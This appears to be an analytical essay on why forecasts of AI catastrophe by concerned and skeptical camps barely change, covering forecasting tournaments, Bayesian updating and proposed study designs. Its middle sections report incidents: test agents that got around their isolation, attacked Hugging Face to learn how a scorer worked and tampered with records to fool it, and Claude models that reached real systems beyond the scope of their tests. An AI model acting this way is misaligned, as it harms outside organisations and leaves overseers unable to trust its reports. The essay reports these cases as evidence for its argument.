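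Persuasion may not have caused even the fall in the experts' estimates. Karger mentions news about AI safety as another possible cause, and warns that the usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent, although participants had been discussing them for months. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left probably wouldn't have changed their minds much, but it's hard to be sure.

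Karger read the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. An expert might cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. They could go back and forth like this without making progress. In other exchanges, people changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

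Some participants later blamed tiredness, because the two groups met only after months of work. One wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. If so, the tournament itself may have caused some of the entrenchment. But the 2023 study replaced the teams with pairs from opposite camps and added moderated calls, and the estimates still hardly moved.

### Bayesians, or people looking for support?

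Karger and colleagues would find the tournament's result puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if the participants were "boundedly rational", meaning that they had limited time and attention, relied on shortcuts, and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. People might do this more freely when the right answer won't be known for many years.

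The lack of convergence is evidence against the two camps being Bayesians who started with the same beliefs, but not against their being Bayesians at all. Robert Aumann showed in a 1976 paper that if two Bayesians start with the same prior beliefs, and each one's current probability is common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Those prior beliefs include beliefs about what each piece of evidence would mean. People who differ about that can reason correctly and still disagree, as the two chess spectators did.

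More direct evidence also comes from Karger and colleagues, who found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. We would expect this pattern if people forecast with less restraint when they had no prospect of being proved wrong. In an interview, Karger said that when the researchers compared the most and least worried thirds of participants, they found hardly any short-range questions on which the two groups differed much.

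However, people who sincerely expect dangerous AI in about 2045 should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The danger they expect would begin at about the same time as feedback on their forecasts ends, so the pattern can't show which of the two makes their forecasts extreme.

On another question in the tournament, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids. No one will score those forecasts soon either, but both groups could consult a long record of asteroid impacts, which is probably why they agreed. This is slight evidence that a long wait for feedback isn't enough to make forecasters disagree. Disagreement may also require evidence thin enough to support very different answers.

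The strong proponents also expected other people's long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were. Some of this error is reasonable, since your own opinion is a clue to what other informed people think. But a person who doesn't realize how many informed people disagree is missing a reason to reconsider. The error is better evidence of bias than the proponents' extreme forecasts are, although it may reflect who they usually talk to rather than what they want to believe.

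Both findings concern people who were very worried about AI, but feedback is just as unlikely to prove the skeptics wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will appear to be right every year that the world survives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions, so those results gave neither group much reason to defer to the other.

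### Promises to change one's mind

In 2023, participants in both camps named events that would move them a long way toward the other camp's view. Skeptics named red flags, such as the evaluators' finding, which would raise their median estimate tenfold. Concerned participants named green flags, such as a theoretical solution to alignment, which would remove most of their worry.

People with completely closed minds would be unlikely to give these answers. But it is easy to promise to change your mind if something happens that you think almost certainly won't. The median skeptic gave the evaluators' finding a 1% chance, so an entrenched skeptic might make the same promise as an open-minded one.

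The question about alignment researchers was more likely to change the minds of the concerned, who saw a 20% chance that those researchers would halve their own risk estimates. But the concerned would then be following people they already trusted. If those researchers are also waiting for their colleagues to change their minds, a whole camp's estimates can stay the same without any one member being biased.

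It is also easier to be fair-minded about an imaginary result. The question states that the evaluators have reached their conclusion, whereas a real result would come with a particular experimental setup and critics who dispute it. Kim's condition that the result must not be a toy demonstration is sensible, but a reluctant skeptic could use it to dismiss a real result.

Tetlock tested promises like these in the research for his 2005 book. He asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. These answers determine how far the experts should move afterward. Suppose someone is 80% sure of their own view, and gives an outcome a 20% chance if that view is right and a 60% chance if the rival is. If the outcome occurs, their confidence should fall to

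(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%.

When events went against Tetlock's experts, they generally moved much less than their own numbers required.

So we should expect some skeptics to raise their estimates less than tenfold if a red flag appears, and some of the concerned to lower theirs less than they said they would after a green one. But people can also underestimate how much they will change their estimates, as some of the concerned seem to have done before politicians took up AI risk in 2023.

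### Experiments on changing minds

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for entrenchment directly. The researchers disagreed about whether conservatives, political extremists or neither are especially rigid. They began with 44 measures of rigidity and agreed unanimously on only one, how far people move toward new evidence.

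They then looked for similar kinds of evidence that pointed in opposite directions. For example, they paired the statement that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents with the statement that state economies do better under Republican governors. A pretest with 2,012 people helped them choose balanced pairs, and sources that neither side particularly distrusted.

Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with extreme politics were also slightly more rigid. The effect of extremism was consistent in the second study, but in the first it appeared only for general extremism, not for extreme views on social or economic issues.

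If extreme opinions about AI work the same way, merely holding one shouldn't make a person much harder to persuade. But the participants were members of the public judging short political statements, and presumably few had careers that depended on the answers. The comparison also shows only that some groups were about as rigid as others, so all of them could have been changing their views much less than they should have.

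Two experiments used arguments about AI itself. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%.

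| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew more changed their estimates less, even though they had started with similar ones. This would make sense if experts were entrenched, but also if they had already taken the arguments into account.

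The experts' slight fall means very little, because it comes from two people. If each expert had been as likely to go up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten experts went up. The answer ranges were up to 20 points wide, so smaller changes could go unnoticed. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many newcomers were persuaded and how many just gave the answer that seemed expected.

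The other experiment suggests that even people with no position to defend often don't change their estimates. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. On average, the arguments for AI risk raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and changes were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

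One of the arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. In the first poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. People also changed their estimates more often when they entered them with a slider, perhaps because it was hard to select the same number twice.

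We can't apply these percentages to experts, who usually have a considered estimate and remember it. But nearly two-thirds of the poll's respondents kept their estimate, and few of them can have had jobs or reputations that depended on AI risk. If most people keep their estimate when given an argument, we don't need a special motive to explain why an expert does the same.

Outside the two camps, people's estimates moved enormously without any argument. In a 2024 interview, Karger described a survey for the 2022 tournament in which several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers then showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up without the lowest of those examples, several people chose the lowest number they saw. These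 respondents weren't entrenched, but they hardly had an estimate to defend. At the time of the interview, the researchers hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters.

### Can one-sided scrutiny be rational?

Dorst argues that behavior that looks motivated can be a rational response to ambiguous evidence, by which he means evidence that leaves you reasonably unsure how confident it should make you. His example in *Evidence* is two spoons of similar length. You look at them and become 70% confident that the top one is longer. But you know that you sometimes misjudge such things, so you should allow that what you saw may really support 60% or 80% confidence.

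This doubt conflicts with the seemingly obvious rule that if you learn how confident your evidence should make you, you should be exactly that confident. Dorst proves that anyone who always follows this rule must already be certain that there is no such doubt. He replaces it with a weaker rule called Trust. Roughly, if you learn that your evidence supports at least 70% confidence, you should be at least 70% confident. People who follow Trust should still always prefer using free evidence to ignoring it, but they no longer have to expect their confidence to stay the same on average.

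In his paper on rational polarization, Dorst applies this to a word puzzle. Suppose I toss a coin and show you some letters with gaps between them. If the coin landed heads, you can complete the letters to make a word, and if it landed tails, you can't. Say you find the word half the time when there is one. You will then find it in a quarter of all cases and be certain of heads. In the other three-quarters, a standard Bayesian would fall from 50% to 33%, and the average would still be 50%. But when you find nothing, you may be unsure whether the letters looked like a word and you should have seen it. If it is reasonable to fall only to 40% in those cases, your average confidence in heads will be

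0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%.

Someone with the opposite puzzle, in which a word means tails, would drift toward tails, and both people would be trying to get the right answer.

Looking for flaws in a study is a similar kind of search. A skeptic who finds a serious flaw in an alarming test result can safely discount it, and one who finds none may reasonably suspect that they missed one. The concerned can do the same with reassuring results. Over the years the two camps could come to disagree more, even if everyone was honest and spent their effort on the results that surprised them most.

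I don't think this clears either camp, because a motive can still influence which results people examine. Someone worried about this could examine a few results they liked just as closely and see how often they found flaws. Dorst's argument shows that one-sided scrutiny can be innocent, but we would need to know more about the participants to say that theirs was.

His account also makes it harder to justify ignoring people who disagree. Dorst argues that if a colleague who judges lengths as well as you do looks at the same spoons and isn't confident that the top one is longer, you should become less confident too, because you can't be sure you have read the evidence correctly. Some of the 2023 participants evidently thought the other camp was worse at judging AI risk, which would excuse them from changing their estimates. But we can't tell from the study whether they decided this before or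 after learning what the other camp believed.

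## Have estimates moved as the evidence came in?

Some participants changed their estimates during the 2023 study, and most wrote down why. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three participants attributed their decreases to the political response to AI. One halved their estimate and mentioned a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk even more seriously than the participant had expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after realizing that they had left regulation out of their original model.

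As Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out, this doesn't fit well with how little the group had expected particular policies to matter. For example, one question was whether the US government would adopt at least five of 12 policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser had published at Open Philanthropy. That question scored only 0.44% of the maximum, and a yes would have lowered the group's median by a little over a quarter, to 18%.

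This may be less inconsistent than it looks, because the concerned already gave a 65% chance to at least four of Muehlhauser's ideas, and people who expect a law learn little when it passes. They can still be surprised by how soon politicians start paying attention. This explanation doesn't cover the person who had forgotten about regulation. People can't predict how they'll react to something they haven't thought about, so that person's answers to the policy questions deserve little weight.

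Six estimates fell and none rose, but this is weaker evidence of a pattern than it looks because three of the falls were responses to the same news. If six estimates were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, they would all move the same way one time in 32. Counting the three related falls as a single movement raises that chance to one in eight.

The skeptics revised their estimates both up and down, mostly because they had reconsidered the question. One went from 0.05% to 0.07%, reasoning that 77 years is a long time. Another went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse would count even if the last people died after 2100, and partly after learning how worried some AI developers were. This person then lowered the estimate to 0.2% after working out that the study's economic threshold implied the death of at least 85% of humanity.

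The most worried skeptic did react to the news. They raised their estimate after a discussion of convergent subgoals, then lowered it to 2% after the study had formally ended, because they expected regulation to restrict open-source work and the technology to stagnate. The concerned had lowered theirs because governments might make AI safer. AI has improved very quickly since, so to be consistent the skeptic should have reversed at least the part of the cut that was based on stagnation.

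People who change their estimates a lot because of the news aren't entrenched, and they evidently think some of this decade's events are relevant to 2100. But only a few participants reacted this way, and five of the concerned didn't change their estimates at all. The study's record of all 22 participants ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover their reactions to the much more eventful years that followed.

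### Which of the 2023 questions have answers?

The participants said how they expected to react to certain events, and some of those events have now happened. The table shows where six questions stood in December 2026. All six have until about 2030 to resolve.

| Event by 2030 | Status | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: skeptics |
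|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | Met | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Disputed | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Not met | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI after it seeks power | Disputed | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
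| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | Not met | 17% | 3% | 32% | 0.25% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | Apparently not met | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900 and the Millennium Prize list from 2000. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists and had been open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026.

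Both camps had thought this unlikely, but the skeptics gave it twice the chance that the concerned did. An onlooker who had trusted the camps equally should therefore move slightly toward the skeptics, to odds of two to one in their favor. Although it is among AI's most impressive achievements, the participants had expected to learn almost nothing about catastrophe from it. It scored 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic.

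The coding question is harder to settle. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and it can produce programs much longer than 10,000 lines. But "reliably" and "bug-free" are very strict conditions for code of that length, and people could argue about them for years.

### What did the evaluators find?

METR's work since 2023 has addressed the evaluator question more directly but hasn't answered it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but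 mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

That was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's own internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

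This evidence doesn't establish whether AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, each more capable model makes the evidence less reassuring.

Three and a half years without a positive finding also shouldn't have moved anyone far. Yael, the concerned participant in the study's median pair, gave the finding a 31.5% chance. Suppose Yael thought it equally likely to come at any time before the end of 2030. By December 2026 the remaining chance would be about 20%, and Yael's estimate of catastrophe should be

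0.20 × 30.5% + 0.80 × 19.4% = 21.6%,

down from 22.9%. If Yael expected the abilities to appear late in the decade, the fall should be smaller still.

### Does the Hugging Face break-in count?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from each other had discovered a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how a program would score them, even though they recognized that attacking was out of bounds.

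The question about disabling an AI requires that the developer's system show at least one "power-seeking" behavior from a list and that the developer then try to disable or destroy it. Hacking on its own initiative is on the list, so the break-in very likely meets the first condition.

Other incidents might satisfy it too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which makes the behavior harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave another Claude model, Mythos 5, internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of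 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

The question is disputed because of its second part. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine OpenAI's planned response, so their report can't settle it. The wording also leaves unclear what counts as disabling a system. Developers stop individual runs all the time, so almost any incident would qualify if that were enough, but very few would if the developer had to retire the model for good.

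The ruling would matter more than the answer to the mathematics question. A ruling of yes would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned group's from 25% to 30%. The concerned group had also considered that ruling six times as likely as the skeptics had, so an observer who was initially 50% confident in the concerned group's view of AI should become 86% confident in it.

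In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described the break-in as a major warning shot. In the 2023 study, a "warning shot" meant more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days, and the break-in fell far short of that. It also doesn't clearly count as AI showing that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period, the subject of another question in the study. The agents tampered with records of what they had done, but where they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

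Outside reviewers examined Anthropic under agreements with the company, which could have vetoed the October review. The question about required testing can be answered yes only if a government rule requires it, and there seems to be no general federal rule. If there is still none at the end of 2030, the result will favor the skeptics by a factor of 4.5.

Together, these answers mean that the 22 could have updated on everything since 2023 as they said they would and still be close to their original estimates. A skeptic whose answers matched the group's medians would be at about 0.1%, or 0.2% if the shutdown question resolved as a yes. Finding such a skeptic at 0.1% today wouldn't be good evidence of entrenchment.

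But the promises cover only the events that somebody thought to ask about, and no question described hundreds of agents working together to cheat on a test and attacking an outside company along the way. The camps could easily interpret this differently. A concerned person might stress that the agents knew they were out of bounds and went ahead. A skeptic might reply that they were trying to pass a test, and that some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, which is odd behavior for systems that supposedly put their own goals and survival first. Both descriptions are accurate, so the dispute would be about which facts matter.

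### Who was right about the short run?

The 2022 tournament has a clearer record because many of its questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

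| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, by a factor of two to four each time. Multiplied together, the results favor their picture of AI progress by about 65 to one. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but they all depended on how fast the same kind of AI improved. If the four together count as only one typical question, the factor is about 2.8.

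On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, the experts more so than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real figure was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts predicted 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters 32 times. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

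This fits the idea that the groups differ in how fast they generally expect the world to change. The support is weak because the experts on climate and on AI were mostly different people, and specialists may simply be too hopeful about their own fields. It does suggest that habitually expecting either fast or slow change is unreliable. Someone who always expects slow change will seem right about most technologies but be badly wrong about a few.

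These errors largely canceled out. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether people who made accurate short-run forecasts tended to give high or low estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. We would expect this if short-run events provide little evidence about 2100, but also if the test was too weak to find a relationship. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so they did little to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones.

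Pooling forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Nobody knows whether this holds for a question about 2100, but it is a reason for both camps to give other people's forecasts some weight.

### The same people, or different people?

Finding out whether risk estimates have moved requires asking for them more than once, preferably from the same people. The tournament did this over a few months, but about half of its experts dropped out. Comparing different studies is less reliable. The AI experts in 2022 finished with a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, and the concerned participants in 2023 started at 25% for existential catastrophe. The institute had recruited the 2023 group because it expected them to give high figures, so the gap doesn't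 show that estimates rose eightfold during the year of ChatGPT. The definition matters too, since the same 2022 experts gave 12% for a broader kind of catastrophe.

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers similar questions in several surveys. In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would eventually have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That estimate stayed the same while the researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys.

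That is suggestive, but these were different samples, and the 2023 survey drew on authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the 13-year shift could come from who answered. Individual estimates could also have moved a good deal while the median stayed at 5%. People tend to choose round numbers, so many could become slightly more worried without moving the median, and large changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

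A panel that keeps the same members avoids most of these problems. The institute announced one for experts' predictions about AI progress rather than risk. The 2023 question that mattered most to the skeptics assumed that someone would survey the tournament's superforecasters again in 2030. Those superforecasters have since seen AI beat their expectations on all four measures above. If their risk estimate is still about 0.4% in 2030, it must have depended very little on how fast AI would improve.

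### Sooner is not the same as more dangerous

Some forecasters changed their timelines sharply in late 2026. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, the earliest forecast among them had been a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

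These revisions are about when powerful AI will arrive. An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 combines that with how dangerous the AI would be:

chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

In 2023, both camps already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. If they became certain that it was coming, and nothing else changed, the concerned group's risk estimate would rise from 25% to about 28%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 0.11%. News that powerful AI will arrive in a few years therefore can't raise either estimate much just by making its arrival more certain. This calculation leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI.

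An earlier arrival date can have more effect through the other part of the estimate. If AI arrives in 2027 instead of 2045, researchers have 18 fewer years to learn how to control it, so a concerned person might reasonably become much more worried. But an earlier date also leaves less time for someone to invent more dangerous kinds of AI before people gain experience with the present kind.

The skeptics could have even more reason to reconsider, because they expected most of the harm to come after 2100. If faster progress moved all of the next century's risk into this one, their 7.6% chance of severe harm from AI before 2100 would rise to almost 20%. Both figures include harms much milder than extinction, so their estimate of existential catastrophe could stay far lower.

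Many skeptics would probably not accept that faster progress in one area brings everything else forward too. AI that does excellent research doesn't by itself remove the delays they expected from robotics and slow adoption. A skeptic could therefore agree with every date in the November forecasts and barely change their risk estimate.

This makes general stubbornness a less convincing explanation for steady risk estimates. The AI Futures Project had a well-known public position on timelines and still moved it by years when it saw new data. But its members were already worried about AI, and the revision took them further in a direction they had long argued for. A similar published revision from a well-known skeptic would be stronger evidence against stubbornness.

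## What evidence would separate the four explanations?

Eve, a participant, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve also saw a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but would have stayed at 3% whether or not it happened, so the question scored zero. The example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public archive of the study's anonymized data and code.

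All four explanations fit that zero. Eve might already know so much that one more incident would add nothing, or such a breach might be equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Eve might think that only other kinds of evidence count, or might not want to change. Asking Eve probably wouldn't show which explanation is right. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars whose beliefs hadn't shifted cited strong evidence for their original hypothesis, and an entrenched person would probably do the same.

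The explanations can also all be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding would triple someone's odds of catastrophe if the danger were close. Because 2100 is far away, it should multiply them by only 1.8. That factor falls to 1.4 because the person already knew of similar findings, to 1.2 because they distrust the people who made this one, and to 1.1 because they dislike the conclusion. An onlooker sees only the final 1.1 and can't tell how much each reason contributed.

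### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we should expect from seven tests if each explanation were the main one.

| Test | Resilience | Entrenchment | Different worldviews | Undiagnostic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme events and combinations | Estimates move once the evidence is strong enough | People promise large changes only for events they think won't happen | Different combinations move each camp | Near-term combinations move nobody, but later events do |
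| Equally strong evidence for and against | Small moves in both directions | Smaller moves on unwelcome evidence | Balanced moves, if each person judges the strength | Hardly any movement |
| Blind ratings of evidence | Ratings stay the same after people learn the result | Ratings fall if the result is unwelcome | Camps differ while blind, or once they learn the source | Both camps rate the evidence as weak |
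| Asking again without news | Very similar answers | Same main estimate, perhaps with different supporting answers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Promised and actual changes | Both small | Actual changes fall short when unwelcome | They match, but differ between camps | Both near zero |
| The other camp's model | People can use it and have evidence against it | People choose inputs that protect their estimate | It gives them a very different answer from their own model | Both models predict a similar decade |
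| A dispute with a known answer | Those who move least are usually right | The same people resist strong evidence | The same division reappears | People converge when the evidence is good |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, explains that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict anything about an experiment that doesn't test it directly. It adds that researchers who insist on a prediction from every theory can end up testing something peripheral. This problem is worst in the worldview column, because "worldview" predicts little until someone specifies what each camp trusts.

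Resilience and undiagnostic evidence are especially hard to separate, because a well-informed person like Mark and a guesser like Nina can both look steady. Someone like Lena can help, because she knows less than Mark and would react to a faulty part but not to a green van. Likewise, if well-briefed newcomers to AI risk would change their estimates after some event and veterans wouldn't, the event may well be relevant, and the veterans may have enough evidence to outweigh it. The newcomers could also be naive, so this comparison is only a start.

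### Extreme events and combinations

The 2023 participants considered one event at a time. A better survey would choose four events and ask each person how likely each event is, how likely all four are to happen, and what their estimate of catastrophe would be after each one and after all four. If each event would double a skeptic's odds and the evidence from the events didn't overlap, all four would multiply the odds by 16, raising the estimate from 0.1% to 1.6%. A skeptic who would only go to 0.2% must think the evidence overlaps almost completely. The researchers could check this by asking how much the fourth event would change the estimate once the other three had happened.

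The survey should also include an extreme event, such as an AI killing a million people on its own initiative. Even an estimate based on strong evidence can change: Mark's would go from 10% to 55% if another thousand parts were all faulty. A skeptic who would stay at 0.1% whatever happened would be hard to call resilient. An answer that they would raise their estimate is less informative, because it is easy to say so in advance.

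Conditional trees are the best existing tool for finding such events. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people for about an hour each, asking for warning signs at successive dates that were each at least 10% likely. They offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and turned the answers into 75 questions. The questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to skeptical superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites.

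The trees also provide some evidence about whether this decade is too early for informative evidence to appear. For a small group of concerned experts, questions about 2050 and 2070 scored an average of 5.9% of the maximum, against 0.63% for questions about 2030, although the experts thought the events about equally likely. That supports the undiagnostic-evidence explanation for the concerned group. The superforecasters' scores for the interview questions show no such pattern, averaging about 1.2% for 2030 and 1.6% for later dates, and the later average falls to 0.6% without its top question. If the superforecasters place most of the danger after 2100, as the 2023 skeptics did, 2050 may also be too early for them.

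The experts' top question was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a human-level AI that passes the best available alignment tests. It scored almost 15% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters, a gap that looks more like a difference in worldview.

The main objection to conditional trees is that they record what people expect to do, so an entrenched person who overestimates their own openness to evidence would score well. The task is also hard. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters' first answers often broke the averaging rule, and asking about combinations would make such mistakes more common.

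### Welcome and unwelcome evidence

A single procedure can provide both the blind ratings and the comparison of evidence for and against. Participants read the design of a real safety study, with the authors and result hidden, and estimate how strongly each possible result would count for or against a coming catastrophe. They rate the study again after learning the result, and once more after learning who ran it. They then give a new estimate of the risk.

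Suppose both camps rate how much a study could show before they learn its result or source. If their ratings already differ, dislike of the result can't be the reason, which would favor a difference in worldview. If ratings fall after an unwelcome result, but not after an equally surprising welcome one, that would favor entrenchment. A fall that comes only when people learn the source is harder to interpret, because they may have good reasons to distrust it. If both camps rate every study as weak while blind, the evidence itself is probably the problem. Blinding won't always work, though, because experts may recognize a study from its design.

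The blind ratings also let researchers compare evidence for and against someone's view using that person's own ratings as the standard. Bowes and colleagues used a pretest to find balanced political statements, but people in the two AI camps may never agree on what counts as balanced.

Suppose a skeptic, Paula, puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. Before she knows what two studies found, she judges that an alarming result in one would be three times as likely if catastrophe is coming, and that a reassuring result in the other would be three times as likely if it isn't. By her own judgments, the alarming result should move her from 1% to 2.9%, and the reassuring one from 1% to 0.34%. She then reads the results some weeks apart, starting from 1% each time, and moves to 1.5% after the alarming one and 0.4% after the reassuring one. In log odds, she has moved 37% as far as she should after the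 unwelcome, alarming result and 84% as far after the welcome, reassuring one. Her bias score is the difference, 47 percentage points.

Suppose that 11 skeptics have an average score of 30 points, with a standard deviation of 60. The standard error is 60/√11, or about 18 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +70, so the skeptics could be badly biased or not biased at all. If the true average were 30, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

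A study would need about 34 skeptics to have an 80% chance of detecting bias among them. Showing that one camp was 30 points more biased than the other would take about 64 people in each camp. If the camps differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, as the conservatives and liberals compared by Bowes and colleagues did, the study would need about 6,300 people in each, which is probably more than have studied AI risk closely. Having each person rate many studies would help, but it would reduce only the variation that comes from inconsistent answers, not the variation that comes from real differences between people.

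A person might also score low on unwelcome evidence because it didn't address their actual reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conspiracy beliefs, which many people attribute to motivated reasoning, fell substantially and durably when an AI answered believers' own arguments with evidence. This worked even when people took the AI for a human. Before calling a skeptic or a concerned researcher entrenched, we should therefore check that somebody has answered their particular argument. This is harder to do for AI risk, because there are fewer settled facts to answer with.

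### Asking again, before and after an event

To measure noise, researchers could ask the same questions some months later, in a different order and without showing people their old answers. AI news is likely to intervene over several months, so they may have to settle for a few quiet weeks. Answers about particular events would be the most useful, because people remember a headline figure like 25%. Large unexplained changes would count against resilience, but steady answers would be weaker evidence for it, since habit and memory can also produce them.

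Noise can give a question a positive score even when a participant expects to learn nothing from it. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%, gives an event a 25% chance and thinks it irrelevant, but carelessly enters 35% as their risk estimate if it happens. The question then scores 1.5% of the maximum, slightly more than the concerned group's median for the question about independent evaluators. Unless participants answer the same questions more than once, we can't tell how much of the study's small scores is noise.

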